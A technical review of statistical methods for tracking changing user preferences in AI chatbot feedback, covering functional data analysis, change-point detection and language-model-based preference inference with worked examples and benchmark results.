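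$$\hat G(s,t) = \frac{\hat\beta(s,t) - \hat\alpha(s)\hat\alpha(t)}{\hat p_s(1-\hat p_s)\;\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}, \qquad \hat p_t = \sigma(\hat\mu(t)).$$

The numerator measures how much more often people say "yes" on both dates than they would if their answers were unrelated. The denominator converts this from probabilities to log-odds.

To estimate scores, they turn each answer into an approximate reading of the hidden curve. If the average user is indifferent, a concise choice is read as +2 and a detailed choice as −2, each with a noise variance of about 4. In the example with a single crossing mode, one early concise choice gives a score of $-1 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times 2 = -0.4$. The predicted probability of a concise choice at the end is then 40%.

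These conversions are accurate only if people's hidden curves stay fairly close to the average. For example, if log-odds have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the overall share of concise choices is about 65%, which converts back to mean log-odds of only about 0.6 instead of 1. A population with strong disagreements would therefore look more moderate than it is.

But when people differ very little, their shapes of change are hard to find. Hall and colleagues simulated 100 people with 8 to 12 answers each and measured the error in the main mode on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (no resemblance). The error was 0.77 when the standard deviation between people was at most about 0.3 in log-odds. When the standard deviation reached 1.3, the error fell to 0.04, but the median error in individual probabilities tripled. An application to preferences would need a level of variation between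 these extremes.

Their method estimated individuals' hidden curves with a median squared error of 0.28 relative to the size of the curve, compared with 0.58 for mixed models. The test favoured their method because the true average was a full sine wave, which the mixed models' straight lines and parabolas could not follow. If preferences mostly stay level, a mixed model may do as well with data from fewer people.

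Kang and Kottas avoid the approximation by using the logistic probabilities directly. Their Bayesian model estimates the average curve and the covariance together and gives a range of plausible values for both. It handles ordered answers, such as a scale from "much worse" to "much better". They applied it to a study that asked students about their mental state by smartphone at irregular times, and the students left many questions unanswered. Of the methods here, this one handles data closest in form to preference feedback.

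### What more people can and cannot fix

With enough people, we can estimate the average curve and the covariance surface even if nobody gives more than a few answers. Yao and colleagues prove this, provided that some people give at least two answers, the pooled dates fill the whole period, and the number of answers each person gives doesn't depend on what they would say. Estimating the surface takes more people than estimating the average. At the best convergence rates that Hall and colleagues derive, halving the error takes nearly six times as many people for the average and eight times as many for the covariance.

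Cai and Hu (2024), in *From Sparse to Dense Functional Data*, construct confidence bands that cover the entire average curve at once with a chosen probability, whether people give few readings or many. Such bands matter for a claim like "preferences shifted in spring", because checking each date separately will sometimes show a shift by chance.

Data from other people cannot fully determine an individual's curve, however many people there are. As the population grows, a person's estimated score converges to the expected value of their true score given their own readings, which generally differs from the true score itself. In the example with one early reading, the estimate would still be −0.5 after a billion other users had answered, and the true score would have a standard deviation of 0.71 around it. Halving that standard deviation would take six more readings from the same user.

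The reliability of the individual estimates also depends on how the scores are distributed. Nie, Yang and Cao (2018), in *Recovering the Underlying Trajectory from Sparse and Irregular Longitudinal Data*, argue that the conditional expectation formula is valid only if the scores are normal. Yao and colleagues had already noted that it remains the best *linear* prediction for any distribution, and in their simulations the error hardly changed when the scores came from two groups instead of one normal distribution. But those groups overlapped so much that their combined distribution had a single peak. A harder test would be a population in which most users never change and a few reverse completely, a mix that random walks and mixed models handle badly.

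Nie and colleagues also warn that inverting the covariance matrix can be numerically unstable. Their alternative, SOAP, fits the modes and scores by least squares, so it doesn't use the matrix or assume that scores are normally distributed. However, it doesn't shrink the scores to allow for noise. For the user with one early reading of +1, a least-squares fit of the crossing mode gives a score of −1 and predicts a complete reversal.

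### When nobody is observed for the whole period

Suppose a company collects feedback for a year, but no user stays for more than a month. The average curve is still easy to estimate because every date has feedback from some users, but the covariance between January and December is hard to estimate because nobody gave feedback in both months.

*Mean and Covariance Estimation for Functional Snippets* (Lin and Wang, 2020) describes this problem in a study of bone density. The 423 participants were between 8.8 and 26.2 years old, but researchers followed each one for at most 4.3 years. PACE smooths between nearby data points, so it cannot give a reliable covariance for ages ten years apart, because no participant was measured at both ages. More participants would not help if each stayed for an equally short time.

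Suppose the correlation between people's preferences in January and June is 0.5, and the correlation between June and December is also 0.5. The correlation between January and December can then be anything from −0.5 to 1. People who liked brevity in January might have come back to it by December or turned against it, and the observed pairs of dates would look the same. *Recovering Covariance from Functional Fragments* (Descary and Panaretos, 2017) proves more generally that two perfectly smooth covariance surfaces can agree on every pair of dates within the observable distance and differ on every pair beyond it.

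Filling in the missing part is extrapolation, as *Basis Expansions for Functional Snippets* (2019) puts it, and requires an additional assumption. There are several to choose from:

- The current preference contains everything relevant about the past. January then affects December only through June, and the missing correlation is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Random walks make this assumption too.
- The correlation follows a formula with a few parameters, such as exponential decay with distance in time. Lin and Wang combine such a formula with a flexible estimate of the variance on each date.
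- The surface has a limited number of modes, all of them so regular that any short stretch determines the rest. Descary and Panaretos show that this makes the answer unique if the dates are close enough together. With two modes and users who each cover a quarter of the period, more than 20 evenly spread dates are enough.

We cannot use the data to check any of these assumptions over time gaps that no user's feedback spans. Bringing back a random sample of January's users in December, even for a few questions each, would be more useful.

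### Repeated sparse curves

A preference may vary within a day as well as over months. A user might want short answers in the morning and long ones in the evening, and both preferences might drift. *Sparse Longitudinal Functional Principal Component Analysis for Episodic Ambulatory Behavioral Assessments* (Pai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of structure in the typing speed of first-year doctors, a possible sign of mental fatigue. Each day gives one sparse curve, with a median of three typing sessions, and the median participant has about 28 days of data.

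In their model, each person has a usual daily curve that changes steadily from day to day, and each day has its own deviation. A person's sessions on different days share only the curve and its steady change, while sessions on the same day also share that day's deviation. Products of readings from different days therefore identify the personal curves, and the extra covariance within days identifies the daily deviations.

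For preferences, this would help distinguish a bad day from drift. However, the model handles numerical readings, and although it can fit flexible shapes within the day, it allows only straight-line change over the months at each time of day.

*Estimation of Functional Principal Components from Sparse Functional Data* (Mbaka, Cao and Carey, 2026) improves the earlier step of estimating the modes and their variances. It finds the modes and variances that make all the readings most probable, instead of smoothing a covariance surface and then breaking it up. The method performed well against existing ones in simulations, and the paper also applies it to the HIV data and to cell counts in the milk of Irish dairy cows. It still estimates each individual's scores by conditional expectation, so the estimates for an individual with two readings are just as uncertain as under PACE with the same modes.

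### What an application to AI feedback would need

None of these works applies functional data analysis to people's judgements of AI outputs. Their data are mostly medical or biological, so they give no direct evidence that preferences follow common shapes or that borrowing those shapes would improve a chatbot.

A first application would need repeated, dated answers from the same people. The number of people depends mainly on the covariance surface. If users are indifferent on average, each pair of answers on different dates contributes +4 to the estimated covariance when the two choices agree and −4 when they differ. Estimating the covariance between two dates with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,600 pairs. If 1,600 users each answered once per quarter for a year, they would supply enough answer pairs for all six pairs of quarters. If each user answered in only two quarters,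 it would take 9,600 users.

The questions must also stay comparable. Chen and Zhang note that models of hidden curves usually assume that an item measures the same thing over time, which they call a strong assumption that needs checking. Repeating some comparisons with the same text would help separate changes in users' tastes from changes in the chatbot's answers. If direct comparisons are rare, a developer could use other signals too. *Functional Linear Regression Analysis for Longitudinal Data* (Yao, Müller and Wang, 2005) shows how to predict one curve from sparse readings of another, even if the two were measured on different dates. Satisfaction ratings might then help predict a user's preference for detail.

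The analyst must also choose when each curve starts. If time is measured by calendar date, the present is always at the edge of the data, where the bands in the HIV study were widest, and there are no later readings to borrow for a forecast. Measuring time from the day each user signed up lets a forecast for someone in their third month borrow from the fourth to twelfth months of people who joined earlier. This works only if new users change the same way earlier ones did.

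A study that collected preference ratings from the same people in seven waves could provide an easy first test. Researchers could delete most of each person's ratings, as Yao and colleagues did with the yeast genes, and try to recover the rest. To justify the extra data it needs, the method should predict the deleted ratings better than a constant level for each person, a mixed model with straight lines, and a random walk.

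Sudden changes would remain a problem even with ample data. If every user starts out indifferent and jumps once, up or down with equal probability, on a uniformly random date in the year, the average curve is flat. The covariance between two dates is then proportional to the earlier one, exactly as it is for random walks. PACE uses only the average and the covariance, so it would fit the same smooth modes to both populations and turn an overnight change of mind into a gradual one.

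## Finding sudden changes with change-point methods

Someone who moves from engineering to management may start wanting shorter answers within days and keep wanting them for years. Smooth curves and random walks spread such a change over weeks. Change-point methods instead treat the preference as constant between occasional jumps. The date of a jump is a *change point*, and the stretch between two jumps is a *segment*.

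When preferences change suddenly, an average across the break describes neither period accurately. For the user with 24 answers, for example, pooling gives 50%. Discounting reduces the weight of old answers gradually, whereas a change-point model can discard them at once and keep every later answer at full weight. On day 120 that leaves 12 usable answers, compared with an effective sample of 9 at a discount factor of 0.97 a day.

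Some evidence suggests that many preferences are stable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traces interests through a million real engagement events and finds that users kept returning to the same category in 77% of trajectories, while their interest faded in 13%. But users can keep returning to a category without holding a constant preference, and an interest can fade gradually. In *HorizonBench* (2026), simulated users by assumption keep a preference until a recorded life event changes it, so the benchmark tests whether a system notices a jump but gives no evidence that real people change in jumps. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift and generational change alongside abrupt shifts in conditions, so preferences probably change gradually as well as in jumps.

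### Fit plus a penalty for each break

*Offline* segmentation looks back over a finished record and divides it into segments. More breaks always fit at least as well, and a separate segment for every answer would fit perfectly. Each break therefore has to earn its place. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the usual criterion, which is to choose the number of breaks $m$ and their positions to minimise

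$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } j) + \beta m.$$

$C$ is the cost of a segment, usually twice the negative log-likelihood at the level that fits it best, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each break.

Trying every possibility is hopeless for long records. Even 24 answers allow $2^{23}$ segmentations, more than eight million. Dynamic programming avoids the search by building up from shorter records. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest achievable cost for the first $s$ answers. The last segment must start just after some earlier answer $t$, and everything up to $t$ should already be divided as well as possible, so

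$$F(s) = \min_{t<s}\big[F(t) + C(t+1,\dots,s) + \beta\big], \qquad F(0) = -\beta.$$

The computer works through $s = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, recording the best $t$ for each $s$, then uses these records to find the breaks from last to first. With 24 answers, it fits only 300 segments and still finds the exact minimum.

The computation grows with the square of the record's length. Killick and colleagues reduce it with a pruning rule. If $F(t) + C(t+1,\dots,s)$ is at least $F(s)$, then $t$ can never again be the best place for the last break, so the algorithm drops it. When breaks keep occurring as the record grows, the running time grows in proportion to the record's length. An older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single break, splits the data there and repeats on each part. It is faster but can miss the best overall division.

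### One possible break in 24 answers

Answers from the same session share a date, so a break in the example can only fall in the five gaps between sessions. For each gap, the table shows twice the gain in log-likelihood from a break there, compared with a constant preference.

| Break between days | Improvement |
|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 and 12 | 4.64 |
| 12 and 70 | 6.28 |
| 70 and 74 | 3.10 |
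| 74 and 120 | 2.40 |

The long gap is the best candidate for a break. A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds $\ln n$ for each extra parameter, where $n$ is the number of observations. A break here introduces two parameters, a new level and an unknown date, so the penalty is $2\ln 24 = 6.36$. The improvement of 6.28 is slightly smaller than the penalty, so the method selects the model in which the preference never changed.

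The penalty counts the date as a parameter because the analyst picked the most favourable gap after seeing the answers. If there had been a reason to suspect that gap beforehand, the penalty would be only $\ln 24 = 3.18$ and the break would pass easily. It would also pass under Akaike's criterion, where the penalty is 2 per parameter, or 4 in total. And if the user had chosen the concise option once more in the first two weeks, the improvement would have been 8.8, which exceeds all of these penalties. With so little data, whether a break is accepted depends mostly on the choice of penalty and on chance variation in a single answer.

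### Change points when there are many options

*Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (Li, Wang and Rinaldo, 2022) extends penalised segmentation to a Bradley–Terry model with $n$ options. Each step provides one comparison between a random pair. The utilities stay constant within a segment, and some or all of them jump at a change point. Dynamic programming gives a first set of breaks. A refinement step then looks for the best single split in a window around each break. The window starts a third of the way from the previous break to the current one and ends two thirds of the way from the current break to the next.

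Their guarantee requires a strong enough signal. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest number of comparisons between two breaks, $\kappa$ the smallest jump (the length of the change in the list of utilities), $K$ the number of breaks, $T$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ a lower bound on the probability that any option beats another. If all pairs can meet, the condition is

$$\Delta\,\kappa^2 \;\ge\; \mathcal{B}_T\,\frac{K\,n^2\log(Tn)}{p^4},$$

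where $\mathcal{B}_T$ is a factor that grows without limit as $T$ does. Long segments and big jumps help, while many options and lopsided pairs hurt. Under this condition, the method finds the right number of breaks with probability at least $1 - 2/(Tn)^2$. After refinement, the error in each break's position is at most of order $n^2\log(Tn)/(\kappa^2p^2)$ comparisons.

For the user with 24 answers, $\Delta$ is 12 and $\kappa^2$ is 2.4, so the left side is about 29. The right side is about 4,000 before multiplying by $\mathcal{B}_T$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the change might still be detectable. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee this at anything near this scale.

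The simulations also differ greatly from one person's feedback. With 10 options and three changes 500 comparisons apart, the method found the right number of changes in all 100 trials and placed them within about nine comparisons on average. The changes were drastic, such as a complete reversal of the ranking. At the example user's rate of one answer every five days, 500 comparisons would take nearly seven years. Li and colleagues also measure time by counting comparisons, so their method ignores the length of the 58-day gap.

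In *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, Han and Lee (2024) let an option's utility depend partly on its known features. This suits chatbots, because their answers are rarely repeated but do have a length, a format and a tone. A change in taste then appears as a change in the weights on those features. Han and Lee choose the segmentation with a description-length criterion, which minimizes the total bits needed to store the fitted model and the data it fails to explain, so the analyst doesn't have to tune a penalty. In simulations without features, with 10 options and 400 comparisons between changes, the criterion found the right number of changes in 98% of trials, compared with 85% for the method of Li and colleagues. For the example user, it also finds no change across the 24 answers.

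Li and colleagues found seven breaks in 36 seasons of American professional basketball, and Han and Lee found nine in the same seasons. Each set lines up with famous events, and Han and Lee cite the match with Michael Jordan's first retirement as support for their results. But 36 seasons contain a memorable event near almost any date, so such matches are weak confirmation. Even with thousands of games, the number of breaks depended on the model and the penalty.

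### Detecting a change as answers arrive

A developer who wants to adapt to a user cannot wait for a complete record. *Online* detection updates its evidence after each answer and raises an alarm when the evidence for a change is strong enough. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced for industrial quality control in the 1950s. If $f_0$ is the probability of an answer before the change and $f_1$ its probability after, the sum is

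$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(y_n)}{f_0(y_n)}\right\}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Suppose a user chooses the concise answer 75% of the time and the developer wants to detect a fall to 25%. A detailed choice is three times as probable after such a change as before it, so it adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ to the sum, while a concise choice subtracts the same amount. Without the floor at zero, a year of concise choices would build up a large negative total, which later evidence would first have to cancel.

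The alarm threshold trades false alarms against delay. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a simple rule: a threshold of $\ln R$ guarantees at least $R$ comparisons on average before a false alarm. The delay after a real change is then roughly

$$\frac{\ln R}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_y f_1(y)\ln\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one answer provides once the change has happened. For a move from 75% to 25%, $D$ is $\tfrac12 \ln 3 \approx 0.55$ nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If we tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 comparisons, the delay is $6.9/0.55$, or about 13 comparisons, which the example user would take roughly two months to supply.

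According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), this formula leaves out a correction that does not grow with $R$, which could matter when the total is only 13. Detailed choices must outnumber concise ones by seven to cross the threshold, and by exact calculation this takes 13.0 comparisons on average from a sum of zero. The rule is cautious, since a lead of six already keeps false alarms to one in about 2,200 comparisons and cuts the average delay to 11. In the example, the lead reaches six on day 120, fifty days after the first session that hinted at a change.

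Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the same detection delay, counted in samples, can last very different lengths of time depending on the sampling rate. In their example, a small shift in a noisy signal takes 60 samples to detect, which is one second at 60 samples per second and two months with daily samples. For a user who answers every five days, 60 samples take ten months.

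Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only modestly, because the delay depends on the logarithm of $R$. One false alarm per 1,000 comparisons would mean one in nearly 14 years for this user, which is stricter than most developers need. Allowing one per 100, or about every 16 months, still leaves a delay of around six weeks. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A fall from 75% to 60% yields only 0.054 nats per comparison, so detecting it would take about 128 comparisons, or 21 months, and the preference may well have changed again by then.

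These figures assume that the developer knows both the old and new levels. In practice the new level is unknown, and estimating it from the answers adds to the delay. The old level also has to be estimated, and the example user had given only 12 answers before the gap.

### A probability instead of an alarm

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid committing to a verdict. Their method tracks the *run length*, the time since the last change, and keeps a probability for every value it might have. When new data arrive, the method

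1. calculates how well each possible run predicted them, using only the data since that run began;
2. lets each run continue, with its probability scaled by that prediction and by the prior chance of no change;
3. moves the remaining probability to a new run that starts from scratch;
4. rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The *hazard* is the prior chance of a change at each step. Adams and MacKay count each observation as one step, but when feedback is irregular, the hazard should depend on the number of days between observations. If changes occur on average every $\lambda$ days, the chance of at least one in a gap of $d$ days is $1 - e^{-d/\lambda}$. With an average of one change a year, that chance is 1% over four days and 15% over 58 days.

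The results below come from applying this to the example, assuming every concise share from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start of a run.

| Day | Concise preferred | Probability of a change since day 0 | Estimated concise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 0% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 1% | 73% |
| 12 | 2 of 3 | 2% | 71% |
| 70 | 1 of 4 | 31% | 53% |
| 74 | 1 of 3 | 38% | 48% |
| 120 | 1 of 5 | 65% | 36% |

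Each estimate averages the predictions of all possible runs, weighted by each run's probability. On day 120, the run that started in the long gap has a probability of 50% and predicts a concise choice 29% of the time. The run with no change has a probability of 35% and predicts a concise choice 50% of the time. A developer who waits for proof of a change would still treat this user as indifferent, while the averaged estimate already favours detailed answers.

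A system can still use an alarm for a discrete decision, such as whether to delete a stored profile. Halme and Koivunen describe Albert Shiryaev's rule, which raises an alarm when the probability of a change reaches $1-\alpha$ and keeps the chance of a false alarm below $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the example would not trigger an alarm. In bandit problems, *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the run-length probabilities to choose actions without waiting for an alarm.

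Other systems adjust their response to the strength of the evidence without using a full probability model. *PaperFlow* (2026), which recommends research papers, moves a user's profile between stable, observing, shifting and recovered states, and caps how far any interest can move in one round. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) trains a network to choose among six responses to a possible change, such as revising the stored preference, restricting it to one context, or holding the new claim until more evidence arrives. When no response is clearly best, the system asks the user, at most about once in twelve interactions. It followed 83.5% of genuine changes in simulated conversations, and removing the questions lowered that rate by 3.6 percentage points. When a user gives sparse feedback, asking one direct question may be more useful than waiting weeks for comparisons.

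The main weakness of the Bayesian method is that its result depends on the hazard, the assumed rate of changes. Assuming one change every five years instead of one a year lowers the probability of a change in the example from 65% to 25%. The right rate can't be determined from one person's answers, for the same reason that the speed of a random walk can't.

### What a long gap hides

We can be sure that a preference changed without knowing when. The likelihood depends only on which answers come before the change and which come after it. No answers arrived between day 12 and day 70, so every date in that gap divides the 24 answers the same way and fits them equally well. With a constant hazard, each day in the gap is equally likely, and the date has a standard deviation of 17 days. A thousand more answers after day 70 would make it clearer that the preference changed but would not narrow down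 the date.

Uncertainty about when the user's preferences changed hardly matters for serving the user today, because the current estimate is the same whichever day it happened. But it makes the change harder to explain. If the product changed on day 30 and the user's job changed on day 50, the developer cannot tell from the comparisons which one caused the change in preferences.

It also affects how to read an estimate for the middle of the gap. If the preference jumped once from 75% to 25%, the expected concise share on day 40 is 51%, almost the same as the smoothed random walk's 49%. But under the random walk the user was probably close to indifferent that day, while under the change-point model they had a clear preference one way or the other. In that case, medium-length answers might not have pleased them either before or after the jump.

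### When the change was gradual

A segmentation method can describe a slow decline only as a series of steps. Suppose a user's log-odds fall steadily over a year, taking the chance of a concise choice from 80% to 20%. With 24 comparisons, a fit with the BIC penalty usually has no breaks. With 1,000 comparisons, the best approximation has about two breaks, and with 10,000 it has four or five. None of these breaks marks a sudden change in the user's preferences, and their number grows with the amount of data.

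The staircase may still fit past answers well, but it misdescribes how the preference changed. An analyst would look for the causes of two or more sudden changes that never happened. The forecast is also wrong, because the method extends the last step flat while the preference is still falling. One check is to fit a straight line or a random walk to the same data and compare how well it and the staircase predict later sessions. The example user has too few sessions for this check to help.

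Online detectors have a related problem with slow declines. A CUSUM tuned to detect a fall from 75% to 25% accumulates little evidence until the preference has moved a long way, so the alarm comes late and any change date it gives is arbitrary.

### Many users, one change or many

If a news event or product update changes many people's preferences at once, an analyst can pool their answers. Suppose 100 users each answer every five days, and all of them move from 75% to 25% on the same date. The 13 comparisons needed to detect the change arrive within a day, so the analyst can date it almost exactly.

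The advantage shrinks when only some people change. If 10 of the 100 users move, the overall concise share falls only from 75% to 70%, and a detector monitoring that share needs about 1,080 comparisons, or 54 days, to detect the drop. Halme and Koivunen review methods that keep a separate statistic for each stream of data and combine them in ways that suppress noise from the unaffected streams. In their simulations with 100 streams, these methods had the shortest delays when only one stream changed, while methods that add up weak evidence from all streams did better when the change was widespread. The developer therefore benefits from knowing roughly how many users a change is likely to affect.

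Pooling data across users doesn't help date a change that only one person makes. If ten thousand users change their minds on unrelated dates, each change needs its own 13 comparisons. Monitoring them all also multiplies the false alarms. At one answer per user every five days, they supply 2,000 comparisons a day, so a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 comparisons produces about two a day. If each user really changes once in five years, there are between five and six real changes a day, so at best about a quarter of all alarms are false. Pooling can help estimate the hazard, because thousands of records together show roughly how often preferences jump and how far.

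Something other than the users may cause a shared break. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift in a deployed system may come from the model, its retrieval system, its tools or the feedback loop. This is another reason to repeat some comparisons with unchanged wording.

### Using known events

The hazard can vary over time. If a developer knows that something happened during a gap, they can raise the prior probability of a change for that period. In the example, raising it from 15% to 50% across the long gap increases the probability of a change by day 120 from 65% to 90% and lowers the estimated concise share from 36% to 31%, without any further answers. If the event has a date, the developer can also concentrate the probability on a few days, which the comparisons alone could not do.

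This works only as well as the assumed link between events and preferences, and if the prior probability of a change is set too high, the method will detect changes that never happened. For instance, raising the hazard after every product update makes the system quicker to discard older, still accurate data from users who didn't care about the update. The developer should estimate the effect of each kind of event from past cases, including cases where preferences didn't change. Product updates and major news stories are easy to date, but a new job or a new baby usually isn't recorded in a table of comparisons, although the user may well mention it in conversation.

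## Inferring a changed preference from conversation

A user who stops rating answers for two months may keep talking to the chatbot. During the 58-day gap in the worked example, the user might have written "I started a statistics course on Monday" or "please show every step". The earlier methods ignore such remarks because they aren't comparisons, although the first could help date a change in preference and the second is nearly a statement of one. A language model could use these remarks to infer a change before enough ratings arrive, or ask the user about a remark that is unclear.

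A chatbot could detect a changed preference sooner by asking about it. In the change-point example, detecting a move from 75% concise to 25% took about 13 comparisons, at 0.55 nats each. If people name their current preference correctly 95% of the time when asked, each reply provides 2.65 nats, so about three replies would be enough. But people may misjudge what they want, and a remark about a new course only hints at a change.

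### Competing hypotheses in words

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user with five short written hypotheses, each with a weight, instead of a single written summary, which would hide any doubt about what the user wants. One hypothesis might be that the user likes concise implementation details, and another that they like broader explanations. After the user picks one of several answers, the system takes four steps.

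1. **Revise.** A language model edits or replaces each hypothesis in light of the choice.
2. **Reweight.** For each hypothesis $h^{(k)}$, the language model scores how well every answer on offer would suit such a user. The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options, turns the scores into a probability $\hat P$ of the choice the user actually made. The new weight is proportional to the old one times that probability: $w_t^{(k)} \propto w_{t-1}^{(k)}\,\hat P(\text{choice} \mid h_t^{(k)})$.
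3. **Resample.** If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, so that the effective sample size is low, the system copies the strong ones and drops weak ones.
4. **Diversify.** It merges near-duplicates and fills the free places with hypotheses about other aspects of the user's taste.

A filter first skips turns that reveal little about preferences, such as greetings. It skipped 49% of the turns in one dataset, and removing it lowered prediction accuracy by 11 percentage points.

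Reweighting the hypotheses would not be enough to track a changed preference. If one hypothesis gives a concise choice a probability of 75% and another gives it 25%, each answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of three. After the example user's first 12 answers, the odds favour the first hypothesis by 729 to one. After the other 12 they are even again, which is the stationary model's mistake in another form. HyperTrace can avoid this because it rewrites hypotheses as it goes and chooses a new set of five for each session, reusing items from long-term memory where they fit the topic.

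At the end of a session, the system blends the final weights into that memory:

$$p'(h) = (1-\alpha)\,p(h) + \alpha\,w(h), \qquad \alpha = (1-e^{-n})\sqrt{1-H}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of informative turns, and $H$ measures how evenly the weight is spread, from 0 (all weight on one hypothesis) to 1 (equal weights). With three informative turns and weights of 60% for one hypothesis and 10% for each of the others, $\alpha$ is 0.46. With equal weights, $\alpha$ is 0 and the memory does not change.

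The factor $1-\alpha$ discounts older evidence according to the amount of new evidence, not the time elapsed. A session after four days changes the memory as much as an equally informative one after two months, and a year without sessions doesn't change it at all. A developer could let $\alpha$ grow with the gap between sessions, which would suit preferences that drift as a random walk.

Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 users from each of two datasets: PRISM, which contains real people's choices between chatbot answers, and PersonaMem-v2, which contains simulated users. After 20 turns, HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of choices on PRISM and 37.7% on PersonaMem-v2. The best alternative, a running summary of up to ten bullet points, predicted 54.4% and 30.4%. When they withheld 80% of the choices on PRISM, accuracy fell by three points for a version of HyperTrace that uses less compute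 and by nine points for the summary, which is encouraging for sparse feedback.

Better predictions did not always produce better answers. On PersonaMem-v2, every method's answers were, on average, closer to an answer the user had rejected than to the one the user chose. The tests also don't distinguish a preference that changed from one the system was still learning. HyperTrace learns only from comparisons, so a complaint about missing steps would not by itself change the weights.

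### Asking first and correcting afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a framework in which an agent learns preferences directly from what people say. The agent keeps written notes about each user. If the notes leave a request unclear, it asks a question before acting. If it acts wrongly, the user corrects it and it rewrites the note. In the paper's example, the agent has learned that Kate drinks tea when she is sleepy. Kate later switches to coffee, but the agent brings tea without asking because its notes seem clear.

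They prove that an agent like this needs corrections. Suppose one of two actions is right until a switch at a random round among $T$, and the other is right from then on. Requests look the same before and after the switch. An agent that is never in doubt, and so never asks, gets no sign of the switch unless it uses corrections. At round $t$, the old action is wrong with probability $t/T$ and the new one with probability $1-t/T$. Even the best plan therefore makes an expected

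$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left(\frac{t}{T},\, 1-\frac{t}{T}\right) \approx \frac{T}{4}$$

mistakes, or 30 in 120 requests. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one per switch.

This result assumes that the user corrects every mistake accurately. If a user corrects only one mistake in ten, the agent makes about ten mistakes per switch on average. The result also assumes that the agent's confidence never fades, whereas an agent with a random-walk filter would have a reason to ask Kate again after a long gap.

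The experiments have four phases. The agent learns simulated users' preferences, takes a test without feedback, learns again after the preferences change, and takes a second test. One set of tasks involves a household robot and the other online shopping. The table shows the share of test tasks completed correctly.

| Method | Household, first test | Household, after change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after change |
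|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, an agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than one with no memory. It rarely asked, because its outdated notes made the tasks seem unambiguous. In shopping, the same method improved after the change, so outdated notes don't always do this much harm. Adding questions to corrections mainly reduced early mistakes and raised the final scores only slightly. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

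### A benchmark for changes that nobody states

If an assistant learns that a preference has changed only when the user corrects it, the user has already received a bad answer. *HorizonBench* tests whether a model can instead infer the change from a life event that the user mentions. Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so *HorizonBench* uses simulated users. It first generates a sequence of preferences for each user, then has a language model write six months of conversations that fit those preferences.

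The generator links related preferences, so one life event can change two to five of them at once. A short conversation then mentions the event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations are consistent with the new preferences and may reveal them. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes emotional support in the form of stories, but after several life events she prefers step-by-step plans. In the test, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost.

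The model must choose between five replies, each of which suits a different preference. When the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies always suits the old preference. In this example, it is the reply that tells a story. If the model had retained nothing about the user's preferences, its errors should be spread evenly, with 25% of them on each wrong reply. A higher share on the reply that suits the old preference suggests that the model retained that preference and failed to update it.

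The creators also removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They gave each question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This left 4,245 of the 45,006 candidates, covering 360 simulated users whose histories average about 163,000 tokens (word fragments). The preference had changed in 59% of these questions.

Of the 25 models tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones and chose the outdated preference in more than a quarter of its errors.

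However, both effects are small on the main test. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so the models mostly struggled to identify any preference from such long histories. On changed preferences, they chose the outdated option in 29.2% of errors, or about 22% of all answers, compared with 19% of all answers if errors were spread evenly.

When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated option much more often on an easier set of questions, which were kept if at least three of the five filtering models got them wrong. That option accounted for 54% of errors on this set, or about a third of all answers on changed preferences. It still accounted for 48% of errors when the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, so a long delay isn't the cause. The models also weren't simply following whichever preference came up more often.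 The new preference usually came up more often, and in histories from two of the three generating models, accuracy was lower when it did.

### What one added sentence changed

The 25 models are no longer the newest. The most recent evidence is a smaller test of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on 200 questions about changed preferences. To separate finding the evidence from drawing the right conclusion, the test had the models answer each question with the full history, then with only the conversations relevant to the preference, and then with one extra sentence in which the user stated the change.

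| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus the stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

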